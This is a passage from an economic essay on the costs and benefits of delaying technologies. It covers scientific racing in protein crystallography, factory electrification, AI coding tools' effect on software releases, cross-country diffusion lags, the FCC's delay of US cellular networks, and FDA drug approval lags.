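A race can also lower the quality of the work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied this in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The scientists usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and build a model of its atoms that fits the resulting pattern. They deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that scores its quality by objective measures such as how closely it fits the X-ray data.

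Hill and Stein expected the most important projects to attract the most competition, so they needed to measure how important each project had seemed beforehand. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each project in its first three years, using only facts available before the work began, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions are rough, explaining about 18 percent of the variation in citations, but scientists choosing a project also have to guess how important it will be.

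They then compared projects near the top of this ranking, at the 90th percentile, with projects near the bottom, at the 10th:

- The important projects were about 60 percent more likely to involve two teams racing to publish the same structure.
- Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, a saving of 11 percent on a typical 1.8 years. This counts only the time after a team has collected its X-ray data, so it leaves out any rushing at earlier stages.
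- Their quality was lower by about 0.7 standard deviations.

Important proteins might be harder to model, but adjusting for their size and complexity reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups that try to model as many proteins as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of them. In these groups, quality fell less steeply as importance rose. The groups also deposited their models more than a year sooner on average, partly because they seldom wrote a paper first. Their proteins tended to be simpler, but their record suggests that scientists can share results quickly without racing.

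In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that a rival was probably working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told they were probably alone. The first group also planned slightly fewer quality checks. Researchers in other fields gave broadly similar answers. Yet in a separate study of structural biology, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish.

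Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but they usually had to start again with a new crystal. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, compared with about $3 billion for the Human Genome Project. The high estimate includes every repeated structure, even those that were no better than the original. The low estimate includes only clear improvements. Hill and Stein still attribute all of these to racing, though better equipment would probably have prompted some anyway.

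An improved version appeared 3.1 years after the original on average, and the best version after 4.1 years. A biologist who needs only a rough idea of a protein's shape gets it about two and a half months sooner because of the race. Someone designing a drug often needs a more detailed model, and may have to wait nearly three years longer for it than if the first team had taken more care.

### What the genome race gained and lost

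The genome race did less damage to quality because the public project was able to fill gaps and correct errors in its existing draft without starting again. The main waste was that the project had to sequence Celera's 1,682 genes again to make them freely available.

Celera's genes spent an average of about 1.4 years under its terms. If each of those years prevented a full year of research on the gene, and if Celera's genes were as valuable as any others, the average loss across the whole genome was about one month of research. The race may have brought the genome forward by two years. Even if Celera was responsible for only a few months of that, its entry added more research time than its terms prevented. At a 3 percent discount rate, getting all the benefits of the genome two years sooner makes them worth about 6 percent more.

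The loss of access was still avoidable. Williams points out that a government or another buyer could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its genes at once. This would have kept the incentive to race while removing the restrictions.

The loss was also small because the public project continued after Celera published its draft. If it had stopped in 2001, the sequence would have stayed incomplete, and Celera could have kept its terms for longer. If the pattern that Williams found held over longer periods, each extra year under those terms would have meant another year of lost research on those genes.

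## Electric power and the countries that adopted technologies late

Once Celera's terms lapsed, geneticists could use its data straight away because they already had the laboratories and training. But many technologies are of little use until their users have made many other changes. Electric motors entered American factories in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity growth did not speed up until the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) restates Paul David's 1990 argument that much of this delay was due to the slow rebuilding of factories. If a technology's arrival and its benefits can be 40 years apart, an earlier arrival may not bring the benefits forward by the same amount.

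### One large motor in place of a steam engine

In a nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran the length of every ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required.

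Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and manufacturers probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. They usually began by replacing the steam engine with one or more large motors. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts.

Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little money, because energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. Even a 25 percent cut in the coal bill would have lowered production costs by less than 1 percent. Electric power was cleaner and steadier than steam, so printers and clothing makers adopted it early, but work on the factory floor went on much as before.

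In the 1890s some factory owners began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. A few owners put a motor on every machine. With no shafts overhead, they could arrange machines in the order the work was done, install travelling cranes and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area.

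In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same machinery, floor space and number of workers. Satisfied customers were probably more likely to report their results, so the typical gain may have been smaller. Even a fraction of the reported gain would have been worth far more than the saving on coal.

### Why the gains took 40 years

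The table compares the spread of electric power with the growth of output per hour worked. The electric shares and the productivity figures used to calculate the growth rates come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* gives the capacity of motors that ran on purchased electricity instead of the factory's own supply.

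| Year | Electric share of power driving machinery | Share of motor capacity using purchased electricity | Yearly growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% | 1.4% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% | 1.3% |
| 1919 | 53% | 57% | 1.1% |
| 1929 | 78% | 64% | 5.6% |

Between 1899 and 1919 the electric share rose more than tenfold, yet output per hour grew no faster than before, which suggests that motors alone were not enough to raise productivity. In the 1920s, productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 groups of industries that David and Wright examined. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for 40 years, rose by about half in that decade.

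The high price of electricity was one cause of the wait. According to David and Wright, utilities' rates fell substantially only after 1914 to 1917. By then the utilities had built large power stations and regional networks, helped by political changes that largely freed them from regulation by town governments.

The other cause was that the old factories still worked. Suppose a steam-driven factory makes an item for $10 in wages, materials and fuel. A new factory designed around small motors could make it for $8, plus $3 to repay the cost of building the factory. The owner has already paid for the old factory, so keeping it costs $10 an item and replacing it costs $11. Once the old factory wears out, a new steam-driven one would cost $13 an item, so the electric design would be cheaper. A better technology can therefore spread only as fast as owners replace their buildings or add new ones.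 Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine where a motor was still turning overhead shafts in the early 1960s.

Electricity explains only part of the surge of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and inflation-adjusted hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to organise work well and keep experienced staff. David and Wright think the new factories and the new labour market reinforced each other. They also suggest that the First World War delayed investment, in which case some of the growth of the 1920s would otherwise have come earlier.

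### What an earlier start would have changed

If Edison had begun selling electricity five years sooner, the benefits would probably have come sooner too, but perhaps not by five years. How much sooner depends on what was delaying them. Engineers learned how to lay out an electric factory by trial and error, and they could have started that earlier. But an earlier start would not have made existing factories wear out, the war end or wages rise any sooner.

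Countries that adopted electric power later than the United States are a partial test. Britain had many small local electricity companies, and Parliament did not set up a national board to coordinate supply until 1926. Most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japan's factories had moved further towards electricity than America's by 1930. Many small Japanese weaving workshops had been unable to afford steam engines, so they went straight from hand looms to looms with electric motors.

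Both countries therefore caught up in their use of electric power, but Britain gained less from it. Output per unit of labour and capital combined in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937. That was three times the rate before the war, but in the 1920s the American rate was 5.3 percent and the Japanese rate 4.3 percent. David and Wright suggest that American employers had more experience of adapting to high wages, and that expanding high schools in the United States supplied workers who could quickly learn new routines.

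Britain and Japan caught up quickly partly because they could copy a system that already worked, as David and Wright point out. If every country had started late, none would have had a working system to copy, and the learning would have started late everywhere. One country's quick catch-up is therefore weak evidence that the whole world would make up for a shared delay.

### More code but few more releases

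Software development now shows a similar gap between speeding up one step and finishing the product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI coding tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier, when few would have been using the tools privately.

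The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work unattended. Together they raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes to the code) by 180 percent. But the number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases (packaged versions of a program) by 30 percent.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code and this human work. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code could not make up for any shortage of human work. To see what 0.25 implies, suppose that writing (W) and reviewing (R) both start at 1 and matter equally. Output is then

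(½W⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles but the amount of reviewing stays the same, output rises by about 21 percent. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. Further gains have to come from faster reviewing, much as the gains from electric motors had to come from better factories.

The number of new apps has also grown, but in the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked, total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. If users need time, the benefits are still to come, as they were in the factories of 1909.

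The comparison has limits. The study leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, and the developers chose whether to adopt the tools. An AI system that can also review code might remove this bottleneck in far less time than a factory takes to wear out.

AI coding tools have spread quickly between countries, whereas most earlier technologies took decades to reach the average country. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in the journal Science, estimates that AI writes 29 percent of Python functions in the United States and that the American lead over other countries is shrinking.

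### How economists work out when a technology arrived

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Statistics on telephones or electricity often begin some years after the first use, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the starting date from the shape of the later figures.

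On a logarithmic scale, the use of a new technology usually climbs steeply and then flattens. Comin and Mestieri (2010) explain in *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* that different countries' curves look like copies of one curve, moved sideways or up and down. A curve is further to the right if the technology arrived later, and lower if the intensity of use is lower, meaning that people use the technology less widely and heavily once it has arrived. Rich countries buy more of almost everything, so the method first removes the effect of income.

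In a simplified form, the curve is

log of use = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The number a sets the curve's height, b is a steady trend, and the last term produces the bend. Suppose inventors introduced a technology in 1900, and it reached one country after 10 years and another after 40. In 1950 the first country has had it for 40 years and the second for 10, so the last term is growing at a rate of c/40 in the first country and c/10 in the second. By 1960 the rates are c/50 and c/20. Growth from this term has slowed by a fifth in the first country and by half in the second. An economist who had only the figures for the 1950s could therefore tell which country had started more recently, and by how much.

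Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and that newer technologies spread faster than old ones. In a model of economic growth where late adopters work with less productive equipment, differences in adoption accounted for at least 25 percent of the differences in income per person between countries. This estimate does not show how much poverty itself causes late adoption.

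The method also works less well on curves that have already straightened out. Comin and Mestieri later studied more technologies in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), and kept only the 65 percent of estimates that were plausible and reasonably precise. They acknowledge that another change in one country over time, such as a new policy, could bend a curve and distort the estimated lag. But their estimated lags changed little when they allowed the amount of bending to differ between countries.

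### Shorter lags and a wider gap in use

Comin and Mestieri covered 25 technologies in 139 countries. The average adoption lag was 130 years for mechanised spinning spindles, 47 for electricity and 6 for the internet. They compared Western countries, counting Japan as one, with the rest of the world. The figures below follow from the trends they estimated.

| | Technology invented in 1820 | Technology invented in 1980 |
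|---|---|---|
| Typical adoption lag, Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Typical adoption lag, other countries | 79 years | 14 years |
| Intensity of use in other countries, as a share of the Western level | 55% | 25% |

The difference in arrival dates shrank from about 42 years to 3 or 4 years, while the gap in intensity of use widened. Over the same two centuries, average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 to 7.2 times the level elsewhere. In Comin and Mestieri's model, changes in lags and intensity together produce about three-quarters of this increase. Differences in lags explain a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and the widening gap in intensity explains the divergence in the twentieth.

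Lags matter more when technology is improving quickly. In the same model, receiving every technology a year later lowers a country's output by one year's growth. A 40-year lag lowers income by about 55 percent if growth is a steady 2 percent a year, but makes almost no difference if technology hardly improves. Countries with long lags therefore fell behind as growth accelerated after the Industrial Revolution. When the lags later shortened, intensity of use became the larger problem. In their earlier study, Comin and Mestieri calculated that differences in intensity accounted for 44 percent of the differences in income between countries.

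A country may make little use of a technology because it lacks something needed to use it, such as roads for cars or credit for buying equipment. Powerful groups may also persuade the government to restrict it. Comin and Mestieri do not try to determine which obstacles matter most. If the main obstacle is a lack of roads or credit, introducing the next invention a year sooner would do little to remove it.

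Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended these estimates to newer digital and renewable energy technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. They found that the average lag fell from about 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to about 15 years for those from after 2000. Developing economies used technologies 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones on average, but there are signs that this gap is closing for technologies from after 2000.

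Part of the fall in adoption lags is an artifact of the data. A technology invented in 2005 cannot yet have a lag of 50 years, and countries that still lack it are left out of the average. The average lag for the newest technologies will probably rise once the last countries have adopted them. This effect cannot explain the earlier decline, since nineteenth-century technologies have had plenty of time to reach almost every country.

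### Lags of decades and delays of a year

These studies provide little evidence about what happens when a government or company holds back one technology for a year or two. Most late adopters did not have everything else they needed and then choose to wait. Poverty and weak institutions can delay a technology, limit its use after it arrives and hold down incomes in other ways. A rich country that postpones one product still has its engineers, roads and banks, so it should catch up much more easily.

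The estimates are also too rough to detect the effect of a delay as short as a year. In deciding which lags were plausible, Comin and Mestieri allowed for errors of about 5 years in the adoption dates of the newest technologies and 20 years in those of the oldest.

The studies do support speed in some respects, because the losses in the meantime were large. An average lag of 47 years for electricity means many people lived and died without it. Delays can also accumulate. If a country's rules delayed every new technology by a year, its income would stay one year's growth lower for as long as the rules remained in force, even though each technology eventually came into full use. Delaying a single technology would lower income by only a fraction of that.

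Adopting a technology early can also help people learn what else they need to change, as American manufacturers did with their first motors. People learn this by using the technology, so a delay that keeps it from everyone also delays the learning. Pausing only its development doesn't necessarily do so.

Measuring the cost of a deliberate delay requires a case where customers had the money and companies had the technology, but a regulator had not yet allowed the companies to use it. This happened with mobile telephones in the United States.

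## The delayed start of mobile telephones in the United States

On 13 October 1983, the telephone company Ameritech opened the first commercial cellular network in the United States, in Chicago. AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, had developed the technology, but Japan opened its network in 1979 and the Nordic countries opened theirs in 1981. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which decides who may use which radio frequencies, had been considering cellular service since 1968.

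### Fifteen years at the regulator

AT&T had offered telephones for cars since 1946. One powerful transmitter served a whole city, so each conversation occupied a radio channel for miles around. According to Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, an article critical of the FCC, AT&T's network in New York could serve only 545 subscribers as late as 1976. A cellular network divides the city into small cells, each with its own weak transmitter. Callers a few cells apart can use the same channel at the same time, and a computer passes each call to the next cell as the car moves.

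Such a network needed a large block of frequencies, which television broadcasters also wanted. Davis explains in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* that the FCC gave the frequencies to television in 1958. Much of the space set aside for television stayed empty. In 1952 the FCC had planned for 2,002 stations, but only 603 were broadcasting ten years later. In 1970 the FCC took back part of the band for mobile radio, and AT&T submitted a full design for a cellular system in December 1971.

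The FCC then spent more than ten years deciding who should run the networks. In 1974 it decided that each city would have one network, run by a telephone company, and in 1975 it let other qualified companies apply. The small firms that ran older car telephone services sued, arguing that AT&T would in practice get every network, but they lost in 1976. Motorola, which sold these firms their radios, joined them in opposing AT&T's application to run a trial in Chicago. In 1979 AT&T proposed two competing networks in each city, one for the local telephone company and one for a rival. The FCC adopted a version of this plan in 1982.

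Few people foresaw how popular mobile phones would become. Hausman reports in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997) that AT&T once predicted about one million subscribers by 1999, but there were already 42 million by the end of 1996. If AT&T had been right, users would have lost very little from the delay.

### How much of the delay was due to regulation

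Reason counts the delay from the 1940s, when the FCC first turned AT&T down. But AT&T's 1971 design relied on microprocessors and large software-controlled telephone exchanges, neither of which existed in the 1940s. An earlier grant of frequencies might have encouraged AT&T to develop the system sooner, but immature technology probably caused much of the wait before 1970.

Hausman thinks the technology was ready by the early 1970s and blames the FCC for a delay of seven to ten years. Reason quotes a 1991 study by Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley, which concluded that the FCC could have issued licences in 1972 and that networks could have opened in 1973. That schedule would have left little time to turn the December 1971 design into a reliable service. AT&T took 22 months to get from the FCC's approval of the Chicago trial to its first customers there, and no country had a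 commercial network before 1979.

The trial gives a firmer estimate of the delay. It began serving customers in January 1979, and they were very satisfied, so the technology was ready at least four years and nine months before the commercial launch. The FCC had taken another 20 months to approve the trial, which brings the total to about six and a half years, slightly less than Hausman's lower figure. Companies would have needed some of that time to build networks anyway, but AT&T might have moved faster in the early 1970s if it had known what the rules would be.

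### How to value a product that nobody can buy

A product that isn't on sale has no sales figures from which to estimate its value. Hausman uses an idea that the economist John Hicks proposed in 1940, which is to treat a missing product as one that costs so much that nobody buys it. He first estimates a demand curve from later years, when the product is on sale. He then extends the curve up to the virtual price, at which demand would be zero. Each buyer gains the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. The total of these gains is called consumer surplus, and if the demand curve is a straight line it forms a triangle:

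consumer surplus = ½ × quantity × (virtual price − actual price)

Hausman used prices and subscriber numbers from the 30 largest American markets between 1989 and 1993. After he adjusted for differences such as income, population and commuting time, a 1 percent higher price was associated with about 0.5 percent fewer subscribers. In 1996, 42 million subscribers paid an average of $48.84 a month. A straight demand line that fits these figures reaches zero at about $145 a month. The gain to consumers is ½ × 42 million × $96 × 12 months, or about $24 billion a year, which matches Hausman's lowest estimate.

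Hausman's highest estimate is $49.8 billion. It uses a demand curve on which each 1 percent rise in price reduces demand by the same percentage, so some people keep buying however high the price goes. The area under this curve is infinite, so he measured only the gain since 1985, when the industry's figures begin. The standard error is $22.6 billion, which gives a plausible range of about $6 billion to $94 billion.

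Hausman then asked what consumers lost in 1983, assuming mobile phones could have been on sale for ten years by then. He considered three possibilities.

| Assumption about 1983 | Loss in that year, in 1994 dollars |
|---|---|
| Price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50 percent higher, with demand reduced to match | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50 percent higher, and demand half the 1994 level | $16.7 billion |

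The loss would have been smaller in the 1970s, when fewer people would have had phones. Hausman estimates the total for the whole delay at close to $100 billion. Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley had earlier estimated about $86 billion. *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2000) equates that figure to 2 percent of American GDP in 1983. The two totals are close, but both assume a delay of about ten years.

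### Phones that cost $2,600

Gregory Rosston, then deputy chief economist of the FCC, replied in a comment published with Hausman's paper that the assumption of a 50 percent higher price might be far too low. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. Hausman spreads the cost of a phone over three years, which works out to about $72 a month for the 1983 handset and $7 for the 1991 one. The difference is more than the average monthly bill in 1996. A handset in the 1970s would probably have cost even more.

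In a second comment, the economist Ariel Pakes pointed out that the method extends the demand curve to prices nobody has ever paid, so the result depends heavily on assumptions. He still found the low estimate believable, because some business people would surely have paid more than $100 a month for a mobile phone.

A larger uncertainty is how quickly people would have taken up mobile phones after an earlier launch. The United States had 5 million subscribers in 1990, seven years after the launch, according to Worldmapper, a collection of maps based on national statistics. Hausman's highest estimate is equivalent to about $1,200 a year for each of the 42 million subscribers of 1996. At that value per subscriber, a network that opened in 1976 and grew at the same pace would have been worth about $6 billion to its users in 1983. The loss in that year would reach Hausman's figures only if an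 earlier launch had also brought forward much of the mass market of the 1990s. That market depended on cheap microchips, which improved largely for reasons unrelated to mobile phones. Japan had fewer than one subscriber per 100 people in 1990, 11 years after its first network opened.

A loss of several billion dollars a year is still very large, even without counting the profits that companies missed. But most of the difference between the $6 billion and $50 billion estimates comes from assumptions about what would have happened to prices and demand.

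### Who owned the networks and made the phones

An earlier launch would probably have produced a different industry. Under the FCC's plans of 1974 and 1975, each city would have had one network, and AT&T would have run most of them. By the time service began in 1983, the rules required two networks per city, and AT&T's share was about to pass to seven regional companies when AT&T was broken up.

Rosston argued that the delay may have spared Americans a monopoly. In Hausman's scenarios, a price 50 percent higher lowers consumers' yearly gain by about $16 billion. At 1994 levels of demand, six years of such prices would have cost users about as much as Hausman attributes to the whole delay, though part of their loss would have gone to AT&T as profit. A monopoly might not have charged that much, because regulators could have limited its prices. A single network would also have used the frequencies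 more efficiently. AT&T estimated that cutting each network's allocation from 64 megahertz to 20 raised the investment per user from about $650 to $1,600, not counting the phone.

Within a city, the telephone company's network usually opened a year or two before its rival's, and the rival resold the telephone company's service in the meantime. Hausman found that this head start did not harm later competition, and by 1996 the network that opened second had significantly more subscribers in many cities.

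The delay also helped foreign equipment makers. While the FCC deliberated, Japanese companies built networks at home and began selling them in the Middle East and the Pacific. AT&T fell behind in handsets because the FCC separately barred it from making them between 1974 and 1981. It later tried to catch up but gave up. This was a loss for AT&T, but Davis lists 14 other companies that supplied mobile phones to American users, so customers had plenty of choice.

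### Mobile phone use in later years

The table shows subscriptions per 100 people. The American figures for 1990, 1992 and 1999 are based on subscriber numbers divided by the population. Those subscriber numbers come from Worldmapper, Kwerel and Williams's *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum*, and the Council of Economic Advisers. The Swedish figure for 1991 comes from the web-monitoring company Pingdom, which used World Bank data. The averages come from FRED's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in High Income Countries*, and the last row comes from Figure.NZ's *Cellular mobile subscriptions per 100 inhabitants in the OECD*.

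| Year | United States | Japan | Sweden | High-income average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2.0 | 0.6 | – | 0.9 |
| 1991 | – | – | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| 1992 | 4.3 | – | – | 1.8 |
| 1996 | 16 | – | – | 10 |
| 1999 | 31 | – | – | 30 |
| 2005 | 68 | 74 | 93 | – |
| OECD data published in 2015 | 97 | 113 | 148 | – |

By 1990 the United States had three times as many mobile subscriptions per head as Japan, which had started four years earlier. Sweden had even more. American subscriptions were growing by about 40 percent a year, a pace that would have brought them to Sweden's 1991 level in early 1994. The United States was therefore a little over two years behind Sweden, roughly the gap between their launch dates. It was well ahead of the average rich country until at least 1996.

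The United States lost its lead over Japan in mobile phone adoption in the late 1990s, and by 2005 it was behind both Japan and Sweden. The late launch is unlikely to have caused this, because the United States had already overtaken Japan despite it. Cheap landlines probably reduced the demand for mobile phones. The switch from analogue to digital networks may also have slowed adoption. European countries agreed on a common digital standard, while American companies used several incompatible ones, and digital service became widespread in the United States only in 1996.

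*The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, a worldwide study by Gruber and Verboven, found that a single standard considerably sped up the spread of analogue phones. The United States had a single analogue standard from 1982, so any slowdown from competing standards would have come with its digital networks. The switch to digital also made the original delay less important, because countries that had started early had to replace their analogue equipment too. By 1999 more than half of American subscribers had digital service.

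Other countries that started late did not always catch up so fast. Using data from 1981 to 1997, Gruber and Verboven found that countries that issued their first licences late converged slowly and only partially with the early ones. They attribute this partly to the licensing delays and partly to other lasting differences between countries. In *The diffusion of mobile telecommunication services in the European Union*, they found that late starters in the EU, where countries are more alike, were catching up, but would converge only by about 2006. The losses from a late start can therefore continue for many years after launch.

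Subscriptions are an imperfect measure because they don't show how much people use their phones. Once there are nearly 100 subscriptions per 100 people, they are also a poor guide to who has a phone, because some people have two subscriptions. HistorySaid's *United States Highest Mobile Subscriptions* ranks the United States only 99th in the world in 2023, with 112 subscriptions per 100 people.

With those limits in mind, the American record looks much more like catch-up than a lasting lag. The delay probably cost users billions of dollars a year by the early 1980s, but within 13 years of the launch, Americans had more mobile subscriptions per head than the average rich country. In the long run, the delay mainly changed who owned the networks, and users may even have gained from that change.

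## Drug approval lags in the United States

Patients who wait for a medicine may die before it arrives, whereas people who waited years for American cellular networks could use mobile phones for the rest of their lives once the networks opened. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines before companies can sell them in the United States. Since the 1970s, its critics have argued that slow approval of good drugs kills more people than careful review saves. Economists have tried to measure both effects.

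### What Congress added after thalidomide

Around 1960, pregnant women in West Germany, Britain and many other countries took the sedative thalidomide for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the company for better evidence that it was safe.

Until 1962, the law required proof of safety only, and a company could start selling a drug if the FDA raised no objection within a fixed period. That year Congress required companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug also worked, and to wait for FDA approval before selling it. Testing for effectiveness also protects patients from harm, because a useless drug can have side effects and can take the place of a useful one. Critics still found the new requirement an odd response to thalidomide,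 since the FDA had kept that drug off the market under the old law.

### Measuring the lag behind Britain

The drug lag is the delay between a medicine reaching patients in one country and reaching them in another. The pharmacologist William Wardell measured the American lag against Britain, which had similar standards of medicine and more permissive rules. His *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) covers 1962 to 1971, when nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. *Rx* (1979), an article in the magazine *Regulation* on his team's later count, gives a ratio of three or four to one up to March 1979.

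The gap lasted through the 1980s. According to *The drug lag*, which covers 1977 to 1987, Britain was first with 114 of the drugs that both countries introduced and the United States with 41. The average lag was 1.9 years in each half of the decade before 1988. It was 0.8 years for drugs against infections and 3.2 years for heart and circulation drugs. According to *Hottest drugs in FDA pipeline often get stuck there for years*, the heart drug nifedipine had been available in Europe and Japan for six years while it awaited American approval.

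Counts like these give a breakthrough the same weight as a drug that hardly differs from five older ones. They also leave out the harm from new drugs, which was greater in Britain because more new drugs were sold there.

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman, examined whether the 1962 law had kept some drugs off the market entirely. American companies introduced 233 new active ingredients from 1957 to 1961, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. Peltzman blamed the law for most of the decline and found no sign that the remaining drugs were better on average. Average early sales per new drug rose from $1.7 million to $3.2 million a year, which suggests that many of the missing drugs were minor, but new drugs' share of all prescription sales fell from 20 to 5.5 percent. Some of the decline may have happened because chemists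 had already made the easier discoveries. If the law did cause companies to abandon useful drugs, the loss was worse than a lag, because patients might never get those drugs.

According to Econlib, an online economics encyclopedia, Wardell also estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from more dangerous drugs during the five years when Britain had the relatively safe sleeping pill nitrazepam and the United States did not. The estimate depends on how many of those people would have switched to nitrazepam.

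### Beta-blockers

Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen by blocking the effects of adrenaline. Propranolol, the first to come into wide use, went on sale in Britain in 1965. The FDA approved it for irregular heart rhythms in 1967, for angina (chest pain caused by a poor blood supply to the heart) in 1973 and for high blood pressure in 1976. The official lag for angina was therefore eight years.

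Many patients probably waited less than that. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors can prescribe it for others, although the company is not allowed to advertise those uses. American doctors could therefore have prescribed propranolol for angina from 1967.

Beta-blockers can also prevent deaths after a heart attack, and the FDA's critics usually have this use in mind when they count deaths caused by delay. A Norwegian trial published in April 1981 tested another beta-blocker, timolol, in 1,884 people who had survived a heart attack. Over an average of 17 months, 152 of the 939 patients on a placebo died, compared with 98 of the 945 on timolol, a difference of about 58 deaths per 1,000 patients. The FDA approved timolol for this use in November 1981, seven months after the results came out. If 100,000 suitable patients a year had gone without a beta-blocker during those months,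 about 3,400 of them would have died as a result.

The estimate becomes much larger if the delay is counted from the mid-1970s, when European doctors already had several beta-blockers and earlier trials had pointed to a benefit. But this assumes that American doctors would have prescribed them widely on weaker evidence, when they were slow to do so even on strong evidence. In the mid-1990s, only about half of suitable elderly patients left the hospital with a prescription for a beta-blocker, so underuse still caused deaths long after the FDA had approved the drugs.

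Britain's more permissive approach also harmed patients. British doctors began prescribing the beta-blocker practolol in 1970. It damaged some patients' eyes, in a few cases blinding them, and scarred the lining of the abdomen in others. The manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The FDA had never approved it, so Americans avoided these injuries, but waiting helped them only because patients elsewhere took the drug first and revealed its dangers.

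### The user-fee law of 1992

GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors, found that approval took an average of 20 months, 17 of them at the FDA. Drugs with new active ingredients took longer, averaging 33.6 months between 1979 and 1986, according to *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005).

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, and companies began paying the FDA for reviews. The fee for an application with clinical data was $100,000 at first and more than $570,000 by 2004. The FDA used the money to speed up its work and agreed to finish 90 percent of its reviews within 12 months, later cut to 10, or within 6 months for priority drugs, such as those that addressed an unmet need. It could still reject an application or ask for more evidence. The average approval time fell to 18.6 months in the first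 five years of the law and 16.1 months in the next five.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, credits the law with ending the drug lag. Its *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) says that 70 percent of new medicines were first approved abroad in 1992 and that about 70 percent now come to the United States first. However, reviews were already getting faster before the law. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995) found that approval took 33 months for drugs submitted in 1987 and 19 months for those submitted in 1992. The new money may have helped with some of the 1992 applications, but much of the improvement probably came too early for the law to explain.

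### How Philipson and colleagues valued earlier access

Philipson and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the law from the earlier trend. They studied 662 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2002, adjusting for factors such as the disease, the drug's priority and the length of its trials. Before the law, approval times were falling by about 1.7 percent a year. They fell by 9 to 10 percent a year in the law's first five years and by about 5 percent a year in the next five. From this the researchers calculated when the FDA would have approved each drug if the old trend had continued.

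They had sales figures for 284 of the drugs approved under the law. They filled in missing years using the typical rise and fall of a drug's sales over 15 years, then compared the present value of these sales with that of the same sales starting later. After deducting the fees and production costs, which they put at 20 percent of sales, they found that companies had gained about $11 billion.

The gain to consumers depends on how much of a drug's value the company captures in its price. In the low estimate, the company captures all of it until the patent expires, and consumers gain only from the cheap copies sold afterwards. In the high estimate, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, as in one of Hausman's calculations for mobile phones, and consumers gain half as much as the company while the patent lasts and more after it expires. The table gives present values in 1992 dollars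 at a 3 percent discount rate.

| Who gains from faster approval | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug companies | $11 billion | $11 billion |
| Consumers, before the patent expires | $0 | $5 billion |
| Consumers, after the patent expires | $7 billion | $14 billion |
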